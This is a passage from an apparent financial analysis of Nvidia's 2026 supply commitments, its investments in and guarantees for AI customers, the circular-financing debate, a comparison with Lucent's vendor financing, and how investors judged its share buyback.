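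| Supplier | Nvidia's support | Planned expansion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amkor (US) | Nearly $3 billion in agreements from July and October, including prepayments | Packaging in Arizona and South Korea; Korean interposer capacity up by more than 300% by the end of 2028 |
| Ibiden (Japan) | A prepayment in the billions of dollars | Three times the current substrate capacity at its Ono plant, with the new lines starting up in early 2028 |
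| King Yuan (Taiwan) | A $1.1 billion prepayment | A chip-testing site in the US, in mass production by April 2027 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics (South Korea) | A multiyear supply agreement, amount not stated | Substrates from existing lines now, plus upgrades and a new plant |
| Siliconware (Taiwan) | Amount not stated for October's plan | 15 times the capacity for optical engines by mid-2027, then double that by the end of 2028 |
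| Unimicron (Taiwan) | A capacity reservation, amount not stated | New substrate capacity from the second quarter of 2027, reaching full output in mid-2028 |

(Optical engines convert electrical signals to light, which carries data between processors using less power than copper wires.)

The first Amkor agreement, in July, was worth $1.5 billion (Evertiq, *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement*, 2026). It included a prepayment toward US capacity (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026). October's agreement for South Korea must therefore be worth a little under $1.5 billion.

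Nvidia (2026) announced further plans on 17 November, the day of its results. Kinsus, another Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. The target date is the third quarter of 2028. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a reprint of the release, also describes "multibillion-dollar funding" for Siliconware. That money will pay for packaging lines in Taiwan, which should reach the contracted capacity by mid-2029.

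Overall, Nvidia wants 2.5 times as much substrate capacity within three years and twice as much testing capacity in 2027 as in 2026.

The stated amounts come to about $4 billion. Even if Ibiden and Siliconware each received $5 billion, the total would be about $14 billion, less than 4% of the $390 billion in supply commitments. Most of the commitments must be for memory, chips and other parts. But a few billion dollars for substrates can protect far larger sales, because Nvidia can't ship a processor without a substrate.

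Competitors are trying to reserve the same capacity. Wang (2026) reported in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in data center GPUs, is separately investing in its suppliers' expansion. If Nvidia waited until demand was more certain, AMD could take some of the supply.

### The lower margin forecast

The supply Nvidia has secured may still be expensive. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, above its forecast of 74.0%, but it expects only 71% to 72% in the January quarter. A year earlier, it aimed to keep the margin in the mid-70s throughout fiscal 2027, according to Alpha Spread.

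The outlook in the November release, as TechPowerUp reprinted it, gives the range but no reason for it. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028, which suggests it plans to pass some of those costs on to customers. Memory is probably a large part of the increase. Nvidia had already said in its August commentary that high memory prices were hurting consumer PC sales.

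The switch to Vera Rubin may also contribute to the lower margins. New systems can cost more to make at first, and Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. When Nvidia introduced the previous generation, Blackwell, its gross margin fell from 74.6% to 73.0% in one quarter, which the company attributed to more complex and expensive systems. If the new system is the main cause this time, margins should recover as production improves, but if memory is, the recovery depends on memory prices and how much customers will pay.

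A fall in gross margin from 74.8% to 71.5% reduces Nvidia's gross profit by $4.3 billion on $130 billion of revenue. If the margin stayed at 71.5% throughout fiscal 2028, the reduction would be about $24 billion before tax, as much as the current dividend.

If long-term memory contracts fix the price, Nvidia saves money when memory becomes more expensive. But prices for standard memory chips fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, and a similar fall would leave Nvidia paying more than its competitors.

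### If sales fall a fifth short

The following example estimates what would happen if Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028 were 20% below the forecast of $741 billion. It assumes that:

- Selling prices don't change, and products cost 28.5% of revenue, in line with the January forecast.
- Nvidia has firm orders for everything it needs to meet its sales forecast, and pays for it during the year.
- Operating expenses are $63 billion, the same portion of forecast revenue as in the January quarter, and Nvidia doesn't cut them.
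- Half the value of the surplus parts is lost.
- The tax rate is 17%, customers pay promptly, and capital spending roughly equals costs that use no cash.

| $ billion | As forecast | 20% shortfall, orders fixed | 20% shortfall, surplus orders canceled for free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 741 | 593 | 593 |
| Cost of products sold | 211 | 169 | 169 |
| Operating expenses | 63 | 63 | 63 |
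| Write-down | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Tax | 79 | 58 | 61 |
| **Profit** | **388** | **282** | **300** |
| Payments to suppliers | 211 | 211 | 169 |
| **Free cash flow** | **388** | **261** | **300** |

With fixed orders, Nvidia buys $211 billion of parts and uses $169 billion of them, leaving $42 billion in inventory, more than its entire inventory of $31.6 billion in July. Accounting rules require a company to write down inventory that is worth less than it cost, and in this case the charge is $21 billion. If Nvidia took it all in one quarter, the gross margin for that quarter would be about 57%.

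The write-down reduces profit but uses no cash, because Nvidia spent the cash when it paid suppliers for the parts. Free cash flow therefore falls by $127 billion however accountants value the surplus, apart from a small effect on tax. About $39 billion of the fall comes from the fixed orders and the rest from lost sales.

Spending the remaining authorization at an even pace and paying the current dividend would cost about $203 billion in fiscal 2028, or 52% of free cash flow if sales meet the forecast and 78% if they fall short. If sales fell short, Nvidia would have $58 billion left, but buying stakes in other companies and paying taxes on employee shares at the pace of early fiscal 2027 would cost about $79 billion. It would have to borrow, draw on savings, buy fewer stakes or slow the buyback. Slowing the buyback would be easiest, since Nvidia could cut repurchases from $179 billion to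 $106 billion and still return half of its free cash flow to shareholders.

The $388 billion starting point is optimistic because it leaves out the cash that growth ties up. If Nvidia turned 39% of its forecast revenue into free cash flow, the same share as in the first half of fiscal 2027, the same drop would leave about $162 billion. That wouldn't cover the planned payout, although slower growth would also tie up less cash in customers' unpaid bills.

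On the other hand, the assumption about firm orders is severe. In July, only $87 billion of supply commitments were due in fiscal 2028, about 41% of the $211 billion that Nvidia would need, so it could have responded to weak demand mainly by not placing further orders. The October total probably leaves it less room to do this, and it will have still less once fiscal 2028 is under way. Nvidia is also likely to have surpluses of parts it ordered years ahead, such as memory, even when it can still cut back on others.

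Revenue of $593 billion would be 40% higher than in fiscal 2027. Nvidia could therefore have a large surplus even while its sales were growing quickly, because it had planned for faster growth.

### What happened in 2022

In May 2022 Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the July quarter. Sales of gaming chips then dropped sharply, and revenue was $6.7 billion, 17% below the forecast. Nvidia took $1.34 billion of charges, mostly for inventory and purchase obligations that it no longer expected to need. Its gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5% in one quarter.

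More charges followed, and provisions for inventory and purchase obligations reached $2.17 billion for the full fiscal year. Inventory still doubled, from $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion, because parts kept arriving. The provisions equaled almost a fifth of the combined total of about $11.6 billion in inventory and supply commitments that Nvidia had at the start of that year. The same proportion of today's total would be roughly $80 billion, almost four times the $21 billion write-down in the example, although today's commitments cover more years, which gives Nvidia more time to adjust.

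Nvidia kept buying back shares in 2022. It repurchased $10.0 billion of them that fiscal year with only $3.8 billion of free cash flow, and its cash and securities fell from $21.2 billion to $13.3 billion. Doing that would be harder now because its reserves are smaller relative to its revenue. The $21.2 billion it started with equaled almost 80% of the previous year's revenue, while the $56.6 billion it held in July 2026 is about 13% of expected revenue for fiscal 2027.

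Nvidia can also be left with a surplus when customers still want the product. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations that quarter and reversed $180 million of it the next quarter.

### Why Nvidia takes the risk

Debora Shoquist, Nvidia's head of operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" in the November release. The reasoning is that a shortage of parts costs Nvidia more than a surplus. At a gross margin of 71.5%, Nvidia turns $28.50 of parts into a $100 sale, so it misses $71.50 of gross profit if it loses the sale for lack of parts, but loses at most $28.50 if the parts go unused.

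A standard tool of inventory planning, the newsvendor model, turns this into a rule. A buyer who has to order before knowing demand should keep ordering until the chance that the order will be enough equals:

**Cost of being short ÷ (cost of being short + cost of having too many)**

For Nvidia that is 71.50 ÷ (71.50 + 28.50), or 71.5%, the same as its gross margin. If the surplus keeps half its value, the figure rises to 83%. A company with margins like Nvidia's should therefore expect to over-order more often than it under-orders, and an occasional write-down doesn't prove that it planned badly.

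Recent results support Nvidia's optimism. Wheatley (2026) wrote in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that investors had wondered whether the company would abandon its fiscal 2028 growth forecast after Huang's resignation, but that Kress raised it. Nvidia has also beaten its last two quarterly sales forecasts, which would have been difficult without spare supply.

However, the model understates the risk. It assumes that every missed sale is lost for good, though some customers would wait. It also assumes that the selling price stays the same, but an industry-wide surplus would push prices down and shrink the margin that justified the large orders. And it covers a single order, whereas Nvidia has committed to about three years of purchases, so one wrong forecast could leave it with too many parts for several years.

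## Investments in customers and other AI companies

Nvidia also invests heavily in companies that buy and build on its products. In the nine months to 25 October 2026, it spent $58.1 billion on stakes in other companies, almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent on its own shares, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It had spent $4.95 billion on such stakes in the same period a year earlier.

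Nvidia has also promised to rent computing capacity from some customers and to cover the leases of others if they default. Nvidia has spent little cash on these promises so far, but they could cost more than its equity stakes.

### The largest stakes

Headline investment amounts are often upper limits. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The companies never signed a binding contract for that sum, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round.

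| Company | Business | Announced | Amount | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | AI models | September 2025 | up to $100 billion | Letter of intent only |
| OpenAI | AI models | February 2026 | $30 billion | Committed |
| Anthropic | AI models | November 2025 | up to $10 billion | Upper limit |
| Intel | Processors | September 2025 | $5 billion | Paid in December 2025 |
| Synopsys | Chip-design software | December 2025 | $2 billion | Paid |
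| CoreWeave | AI cloud | January 2026 | $2 billion | Paid |
| Nebius | AI cloud | March 2026 | $2 billion | Committed |
| Coherent and Lumentum | Optical parts | March 2026 | $2 billion each | Committed |
| Marvell | Networking and custom chips | March 2026 | $2 billion | Committed |

Nvidia doesn't report how much it has paid each company, so it may already have paid some of its commitments in full. It can't have paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by late April, because it spent only $18.6 billion on all its private stakes that quarter. At the end of July it still had $25 billion of equity investments to pay for, $18 billion of it by January 2027, and some of the payments depended on conditions.

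The table is also incomplete. Its amounts add up to $50 billion, excluding the $100 billion that never became a contract and the Intel and Synopsys stakes, which Nvidia paid for in 2025. Nvidia spent $8 billion more than that in nine months, so it must have bought other large stakes or added to the ones listed.

On 26 July Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth about $99 billion, a little under half of it in listed companies. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) puts the total at $101 billion and describes it as stakes in the start-ups and AI clouds that buy Nvidia's chips. That description overstates how much Nvidia has invested in its own customers, because the total includes companies such as Intel and Synopsys that are mainly technology partners.

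Nvidia couldn't have raised $99 billion by selling these stakes quickly. According to its quarterly report, $36.9 billion of the $47.7 billion it held in listed companies was under short-term restrictions on selling. It can't sell another $5.0 billion until restrictions end in December 2027.

### Hugging Face

On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy all of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12,930,300,000 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The price seems to have been chosen as a joke, since its first six digits, 129303, are the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

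Huang said the aim was to expand the platform, strengthen its infrastructure and give more developers and institutions access to AI. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. He promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware.

Nvidia has a commercial reason too. The largest AI developers and cloud companies can afford to design their own chips, but businesses that download free models usually have to buy or rent theirs. As more companies run models themselves, Nvidia depends less on a few large customers. If Nvidia broke its promise and favored its own chips, it would probably drive away some of the developers who make the site valuable.

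It is unclear whether Nvidia will pay in cash or shares. A cash payment would equal about 18% of its free cash flow for the first half of the year, which Nvidia calculates without subtracting acquisitions. If it paid entirely in shares at its market value of $3.7 trillion on 18 November, it would issue about 84 million shares, nearly as many as its employees receive in a year. The buyback would then have to offset those shares as well.

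The purchase was still pending on 17 November, when Nvidia's results, reprinted by TechPowerUp, listed it as an agreement to acquire the company.

### Renting back capacity and guaranteeing leases

Smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, buy Nvidia's systems with borrowed money and rent them out. Their lenders want to know that someone will pay for the computing. Nvidia can reassure them by promising to rent part of the capacity itself.

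Suppose Nvidia promises to pay a cloud company $60 a year for capacity that other customers would rent for $100. While demand is strong, the cloud company rents the capacity to those customers and Nvidia pays nothing. Under some agreements, Nvidia also gets a share of that revenue. If the market price falls to $40, the cloud company rents the capacity to Nvidia instead, and Nvidia pays $20 more than the market price.

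CoreWeave has such an agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any covered capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others.

Under its guarantees, Nvidia pays only if a customer defaults. The largest guarantee by far is for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building the campus for OpenAI. In August Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments there. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

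The $105 billion is the most Nvidia might pay over many years. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases as the buildings open, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrinks over each 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating.

Huang estimated in 2025 that Nvidia earns roughly $35 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of data center capacity. At that rate, the 4.25 gigawatts planned in Ohio would bring in about $150 billion in revenue, or $106 billion in gross profit at a margin of 71.5%. A default at the worst time could therefore cost Nvidia about as much as its gross profit on the first set of equipment.

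Nvidia also rents computing from cloud companies for its own research, including its Nemotron language models and self-driving software. The total it had agreed to spend on this rose from $26.0 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's commentary, to $29 billion in July. This is an ordinary business expense because Nvidia needs the computing, but some of the money goes to companies that buy its chips.

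### The other $150 billion

Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in October at $540 billion, $150 billion more than its supply commitments. Osmonbekov reports that Kress gave figures of $32 billion for commitments to neoclouds and $118 billion for guarantees on the November earnings call, which together account for the difference.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gave a similar total two days earlier, which might suggest that little had changed since July. But the $530 billion appears to include several commitments that the $540 billion leaves out:

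| $ billion | July report, including August's Ohio guarantee | October quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply commitments | 279 | 390 |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | 36 | 32 |
| Guarantees | 108.5 | 118 |
| **Total of these three** | **423.5** | **540** |
| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | 29 | not included |
| Data center leases that have not started | 45 | not included |
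| Equity investments not yet paid for | 25 | not included |
| Capital spending | 8 | not included |
| **Total of all seven** | **530.5** | |

On the same basis, the total rose by about $116 billion, not $10 billion. If the four other lines haven't changed since July, the full October total is about $647 billion.

The $45 billion of leases includes $20 billion for data centers that Nvidia plans to hand over to other companies, but Nvidia owes the rent until it does.

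Nvidia will pay nothing under most of these promises if its customers do well, so not all of the $150 billion should be counted as future spending. The promises also barely affect the balance sheet. In July, Nvidia valued its $3.5 billion of older guarantees at close to zero. But the promises could all become expensive in the same downturn, when customers can't pay their rent and nobody else wants the capacity.

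### Following one investment

In November 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the same deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which runs much of it on Nvidia systems.

The calculation below assumes that Nvidia invests the full $10 billion and Anthropic spends 60% of it on Azure. It also assumes that Microsoft spends half of what it receives on Nvidia's products, with the rest going to buildings, power, other costs and its own profit. These percentages are only illustrations.

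| Step | Amount | Effect on Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic | $10.0 billion | Less cash, but no change in profit or free cash flow |
| Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing | $6.0 billion | None yet |
| Microsoft buys Nvidia systems | $3.0 billion | Revenue rises by $3.0 billion |
| Nvidia pays for the parts and the tax on its profit | $1.1 billion | Profit and free cash flow end up $1.9 billion higher |
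| New investors value Anthropic 50% higher | $5.0 billion | Profit rises by another $4.2 billion after tax, but no cash comes in |

Nvidia reports $6.0 billion of extra profit, although it has $8.1 billion less cash than before it invested. It also owns shares worth $15 billion, which may be an excellent investment. If Anthropic's value had fallen by half instead, Nvidia would have lost $4.2 billion on the shares after tax and reported a net loss of $2.3 billion on the whole arrangement.

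The investment raises the minimum that Nvidia has pledged to return to shareholders. Buying the shares doesn't reduce free cash flow, but the $1.9 billion that comes back through Microsoft increases it. The minimum rises by half of that amount, or about $0.9 billion.

Anthropic might have bought the same computing with money from other investors. In that case the deal would not have raised Nvidia's sales, and the $10 billion would be an investment in a growing company. The cash flows look the same whether or not the deal raised sales, so people can agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the financing is circular.

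### How the stakes affect reported earnings

Nvidia values its shares in listed companies at the market price every quarter. It generally values its stakes in private companies at what it paid, and adjusts that value when a comparable transaction, such as a new funding round, happens at a different price. It also has to write down any private stake that has lost value.

These changes count toward GAAP profit but not toward Nvidia's adjusted figures. In the April quarter, GAAP earnings were $2.39 a share and adjusted earnings were $1.87. NVIDIA published the amounts needed to explain the difference:

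| | Per share |
| --- | --- |
| GAAP earnings | $2.39 |
| Remove gains on stakes ($15.9 billion) | −$0.65 |
| Remove the tax on those gains and other adjustments ($2.9 billion) | +$0.12 |
| Add back acquisition-related and other costs ($0.3 billion) | +$0.01 |
| **Adjusted earnings** | **$1.87** |

Changes in the value of other companies therefore accounted for more than a fifth of Nvidia's reported earnings that quarter. The gap shrank to 24 cents in the July quarter and 2 cents in the October quarter. Nvidia still had net gains of $1.8 billion in the October quarter, after a $1 billion loss on private companies, but other adjustments offset most of their effect.

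The gains could easily reverse. If the listed shares it held in July fell by 30%, Nvidia would lose $14.3 billion before tax, or about 49 cents a share after tax. That would almost cancel the boost from the April quarter. Adjusted earnings would exclude the loss, as they excluded the gain.

The adjusted figure is clearly better for judging chip sales. But it leaves out the results of Nvidia's stakes in other companies, which use nearly as much cash as the buyback, so investors also need the GAAP figure to see whether those stakes are paying off.

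### The circular financing criticism

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier funds customers who then buy its products. Burry raised this objection in November 2025, alongside his criticism of stock pay, writing that nearly all the customers were getting their money from their dealers. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, asked why sellers had to keep subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really unlimited.

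The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia gives money to companies that buy its chips, or takes on risks that make it easier for them to borrow.
2. Those companies spend much of the money on Nvidia's products, directly or through a cloud provider.
3. Without Nvidia's support, they would buy less.
4. Some of Nvidia's revenue therefore depends on its own spending, and investors who treat it as ordinary demand will overvalue the company.
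5. If AI spending slows, Nvidia will lose sales and take losses on its stakes and guarantees at the same time.

Osmonbekov quotes James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, as saying Nvidia was "double exposed" to a slowdown. Kisner was more cautious about the claim that Nvidia creates its own demand, which he said a really cynical person could make. He also thought Nvidia could afford the investments.

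In the July quarter, Nvidia's revenue from the hyperscalers grew only 13% from the previous quarter, compared with 25% for all other customers. Tunguz cited these figures to argue that Nvidia was funding the buyers who made up for the hyperscalers' slower growth. He said it did so through its stakes, its guarantees and the longer payment terms that raised customers' unpaid bills to $63 billion.

The October quarter weakens his argument. Hyperscale revenue rose about 23%, while revenue from other data center customers rose about 19%. The longer payment terms also went to investment-grade customers, who can usually borrow elsewhere. Giving them up to a year to pay brings sales forward at Nvidia's expense, but it isn't evidence that they needed help to pay.

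### What Nvidia says in reply

In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia responded to this criticism and to Burry's figures on stock pay. The company said its investments were small relative to its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from others. Kress told analysts that month that Nvidia would invest strategically while staying disciplined about cash, Fortune (2025) reported.

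The first part of that defense is now weaker. In the nine months to October 2025, Nvidia's purchases of stakes equaled about 3% of its revenue. A year later, they equaled 20%, or $58.1 billion against $293.6 billion of revenue.

The stakes are too small to explain most of Nvidia's growth on their own. Revenue for the nine months was 99% higher than a year earlier. Even if every dollar Nvidia invested had come back as revenue, which is impossible because some went to companies like Marvell, the remaining $235.5 billion would still have been 59% higher than a year earlier. The actual effect could be larger than this estimate, though, because a start-up with Nvidia's backing can borrow more from others, and a guarantee can support a whole data center without Nvidia spending anything at first.

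The hyperscalers pay for most of their equipment from their own profits and borrowing. The five largest were expected to invest nearly $800 billion in capital in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At the pace of the first nine months, Nvidia's stakes cost about $77 billion a year, less than a tenth of the five companies' expected 2026 investment.

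But some of the hyperscalers' spending depends on customers that Nvidia supports. On the same call, Nvidia put the cloud industry's backlog, meaning signed contracts for future services, at more than $2 trillion. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would have less reason to buy Nvidia's systems, even if its own finances were strong.

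OpenAI raises most of its money from investors other than Nvidia. In February, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion, Amazon $50 billion and SoftBank $30 billion, so Nvidia provided 27% of the total. But Amazon also sells computing to OpenAI, so nearly three-quarters of the money came from companies that hoped to sell OpenAI something.

In August 2026 Kress argued that the investments were good ones. She expected "excellent" results and said "our risk is limited," according to Fortune (2026). She estimated that AI developers would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year, and said that other customers could use the same systems if one developer changed its plans. On the November call she said Nvidia closely reviews each company and its plans before helping to finance a data center.

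A quarter of Nvidia's forecast revenue for fiscal 2028 would be about $185 billion, more than twice what it spends on stakes in a year. Nvidia therefore can't sustain the AI developers' demand alone, and they will also need a lot of money from other investors or their own customers.

If one developer fails while computing is scarce, Nvidia could find another tenant for the Ohio campus or another buyer for its chips. That would be much harder if the whole industry slowed down, because other customers would be cutting back too. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* notes that the commitments secure customers, power and capacity but leave Nvidia more exposed to its partners' finances.

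### Comparison with the telecom boom

Critics often compare Nvidia with Lucent, the largest US maker of telephone equipment in the late 1990s. Lucent lent money to new telephone and internet companies that wanted to build networks but had little money of their own, a practice called vendor financing. By 2000 Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly 24% of its annual revenue. Nortel and Cisco made similar but smaller commitments.

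One of Lucent's customers was Winstar, which offered businesses wireless connections to the telephone network. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, much of it to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could report more revenue.

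Many of the other new companies failed too. Lucent lost money on its loans and lost the customers, and its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

Nvidia's support for its customers is larger than Lucent's was, even relative to its size. The $150 billion of guarantees and neocloud commitments equals about 35% of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, not counting its stakes. However, much of this support lasts for many more years, and the largest guarantee hasn't taken effect yet.

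Nvidia can also absorb far bigger losses than Lucent could. Lucent generated little spare cash even during the boom and had to borrow to support its customers. Nvidia produced almost $70 billion of free cash flow in six months. Losing half the value of its July holdings would be painful, but the $50 billion loss would be less than one quarter's profit at the October rate.

Another difference is that Lucent mainly made loans, which earned interest at best, while Nvidia mainly buys shares, so it can gain a lot if a customer succeeds. In a bankruptcy, though, shareholders are paid only after lenders and usually get nothing.

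Another difference is that Nvidia's customers reportedly use what they buy. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than they needed, and most of it sat unused after the crash. In November 2025 Kress said that customers were fully using Nvidia's installed GPUs, including the Ampere generation from 2020, according to LongPort. If that is still true, the demand for computing is real, but the people using it may not pay enough to cover its cost.

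Unused fiber kept much of its usefulness, and later internet companies bought it cheaply, but GPUs lose value within a few years as faster ones appear. After a default, a data center full of old chips would be worth less to Nvidia or a lender than unused cable was.

The hyperscalers are much stronger than Winstar, but Lucent had strong customers too. Its biggest buyers were established telephone companies, which also cut their spending when they found they had built too much. US telecom investment roughly halved between 2000 and 2003. If the hyperscalers cut their purchases from Nvidia by a third, Nvidia would lose about $20 billion of revenue a quarter, more than it spent on stakes in the October quarter.

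## How analysts and investors judged the balance

Nvidia's shares closed at $225.07 on the Friday before it announced the September buyback. *Nvidia Announces Largest Buyback In History* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that they traded at $232.58 early on Monday morning, up 3.3%, and at $228.80 by late morning, up 1.7%. The 1.7% gain added about $90 billion to Nvidia's market value. By 27 November, the price was around $149, about a third below the Friday close. Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence of what investors thought of the buyback.

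### Why a rise of 2% is hard to interpret

Nvidia's share price moves a lot on ordinary days. At 40% annual volatility, which would be low for Nvidia in recent years, a typical daily move is about 2.5% (40% divided by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year). The shares moved less than that on 28 September.

A one-day change in Nvidia's share price would need to be about 5% to stand out clearly from normal daily movements. That was $270 billion of market value, more than the whole repurchase authorization. Even if investors had strongly liked or disliked the plan, the day's prices would hardly have shown it.

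Share prices also react only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Kress had told investors in August that Nvidia intended to return more cash to shareholders, and the CNBC host Jim Cramer had spent September calling for a bigger buyback. The share price probably already reflected some of the good news.

The US buybacks that Ikenberry and colleagues studied raised share prices by an average of about 3.5% around the announcement. Nvidia's record buyback increase raised its share price by less, though the comparison is rough.

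### The lowest multiple since 2015

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia's shares traded at about 16.5 times the earnings per share that analysts expected over the next twelve months, the lowest forward earnings multiple since January 2015, according to LSEG data in the Reuters story published by KSL. Its 15-year average was 30.

A share price of $225.07 and a multiple of 16.5 imply expected earnings of about $13.60 a share. At the average multiple, the same earnings would give a price of about $409.

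A much higher multiple of about 24 also circulated that day, which Davis (2026), in *Nvidia Authorizes $150 Billion Stock Buyback*, took from Yahoo Finance. It implies earnings of about $9.40 a share, close to what analysts then expected for fiscal 2027. The two multiples therefore probably differ because the lower one looks twelve months ahead, while this one uses a fiscal year that was already more than half over, and earnings were growing fast enough for a few months to make a big difference.

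Some analysts took the low multiple as a sign that investors expected profit growth to slow, Reuters reported. The multiple is based only on the next year's expected profit, so it can make a company look cheap when its profits are about to peak. If Nvidia earned $13.60 a share one year and half that the next, an investor who had paid 16.5 times the first year's earnings would have paid 33 times the second year's.

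The multiple also determines how many shares Nvidia can buy back. The $235 billion would buy 4.3% of the shares at $225.07 each, but only 2.4% at $409.

### Confidence that demand will last

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that the AI buildout would not continue at its current pace forever, but that Nvidia was signaling through the buyback that "demand for its hardware and services has staying power."

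This reading holds only if Nvidia knows more about future orders than investors do, which is surely true, and if a company with doubts about its orders would not have made the same announcement, which is less clear. Authorizing repurchases costs nothing, so a company with weak demand could approve $150 billion and not spend it.

Buying the shares would be a better signal of confidence than announcing the program, but investors will see the purchases only gradually, through January 2028. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments are stronger evidence than the announcement, because Nvidia will lose money on them if the demand doesn't appear. A month before the buyback announcement, Nvidia had also forecast 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028, so investors already knew management was optimistic.

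Research on other companies gives little support to the view that buybacks signal higher future sales. In *The Information Content of Share Repurchase Programs* (2004), Grullon and Michaely found no sign that companies became more profitable after announcing buybacks. They also found that share prices rose more at companies that seemed likely to waste their cash. This suggests that investors often welcome a buyback more because it keeps cash from being wasted than because they expect sales to grow.

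### A shortage of good investments

Axios reported in May that Wall Street sees big payouts as a sign that a company lacks profitable investments. It added that a fast-growing company that announces a large dividend may be preparing for slower growth. It cited Nvidia's data center computing revenue in the April quarter as a possible early sign of this, since the $60.4 billion total was below the $60.8 billion analysts had expected.

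That sign has faded. Data center revenue in the October quarter was $107.6 billion, above the $101.87 billion that analysts expected, according to Wheatley.

Nvidia is also investing more than ever, which makes it hard to argue that the company has run out of ideas. Its purchases of stakes in other companies rose almost twelvefold in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, and its operating expenses, mostly research, rose 57% in the year to the October quarter.

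But those figures also support a milder version of the Wall Street view. Revenue rose 103% over the same year, so operating expenses fell from about 10% of revenue to 8%. Nvidia can't hire good chip designers as quickly as its sales are growing, and doubling the research budget wouldn't double the number of useful discoveries. Large acquisitions are difficult too. Nvidia gave up on buying Arm in 2022 after regulators opposed the deal.

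Most of the additional investment is going into stakes in other companies, where Nvidia has less control and less of an advantage than in designing chips. An investor could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's own business has excellent projects but not enough of them to use all its cash. That would be a good reason to return money to shareholders, and it wouldn't mean that growth was about to end.

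### Could Nvidia repeat Apple's experience?

Mark Lipacis, who covers Nvidia for the investment bank Evercore ISI, thought a bigger payout might lead investors to pay more for each dollar of Nvidia's earnings. In a note before the May announcement, he said Apple had sharply increased its payouts in 2016 and 2017. Apple's experience, he wrote, suggested that "a large capital return program could coincide with re-rating."

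Apple's multiple rose from about 11 in mid-2016 to about 15 at the end of 2017 and more than 20 two years later. The rise began before Apple sharply increased its spending on buybacks. That spending fell from $35.3 billion in fiscal 2015 to $29.7 billion in 2016 and recovered only to $32.9 billion in 2017, according to Apple's annual reports, even though Apple raised the announced size of its program in both 2016 and 2017. Spending then jumped to $72.7 billion in fiscal 2018.

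At the same time, Apple's iPhone sales recovered, its services revenue grew, Congress cut the corporate tax rate, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway became a large shareholder. Lipacis was careful to write "coincide," and Apple's history doesn't justify a stronger claim.

The two companies were also in very different positions:

| | Apple, fiscal 2016 | Nvidia, autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
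| Revenue growth over a year | −8% | +103% |
| Largest annual fall in profit in the previous ten years | 14% | 55% |
| Forward earnings multiple | about 11 | 16.5 |
| Cash and securities as a portion of market value | about 40% | about 1% |
| Net fall in the share count | 4.3% a year | 2.8% a year |

(Nvidia's growth figure is for the October quarter, and its cash excludes shares in other companies. The last row assumes that it completes the program at $231 a share and that employees keep receiving new shares at the recent pace.)

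Growth is the most important difference. Apple's profit was only 3% higher in fiscal 2019 than in fiscal 2015, but its earnings per share were 29% higher because it had retired a fifth of its shares. Nvidia doesn't need buybacks to raise its earnings per share while its revenue is growing by 75% a year, and at September's price the buyback would add only about 1%.

Apple's profits were also steadier, and it could have kept buying for years from its savings if sales had collapsed, so investors could treat its buyback as nearly permanent. Nvidia has to fund nearly all of its program from current earnings, and its earnings fell by more than half in fiscal 2023. Its buyback would probably shrink in a downturn, which gives investors less reason to pay a higher multiple.

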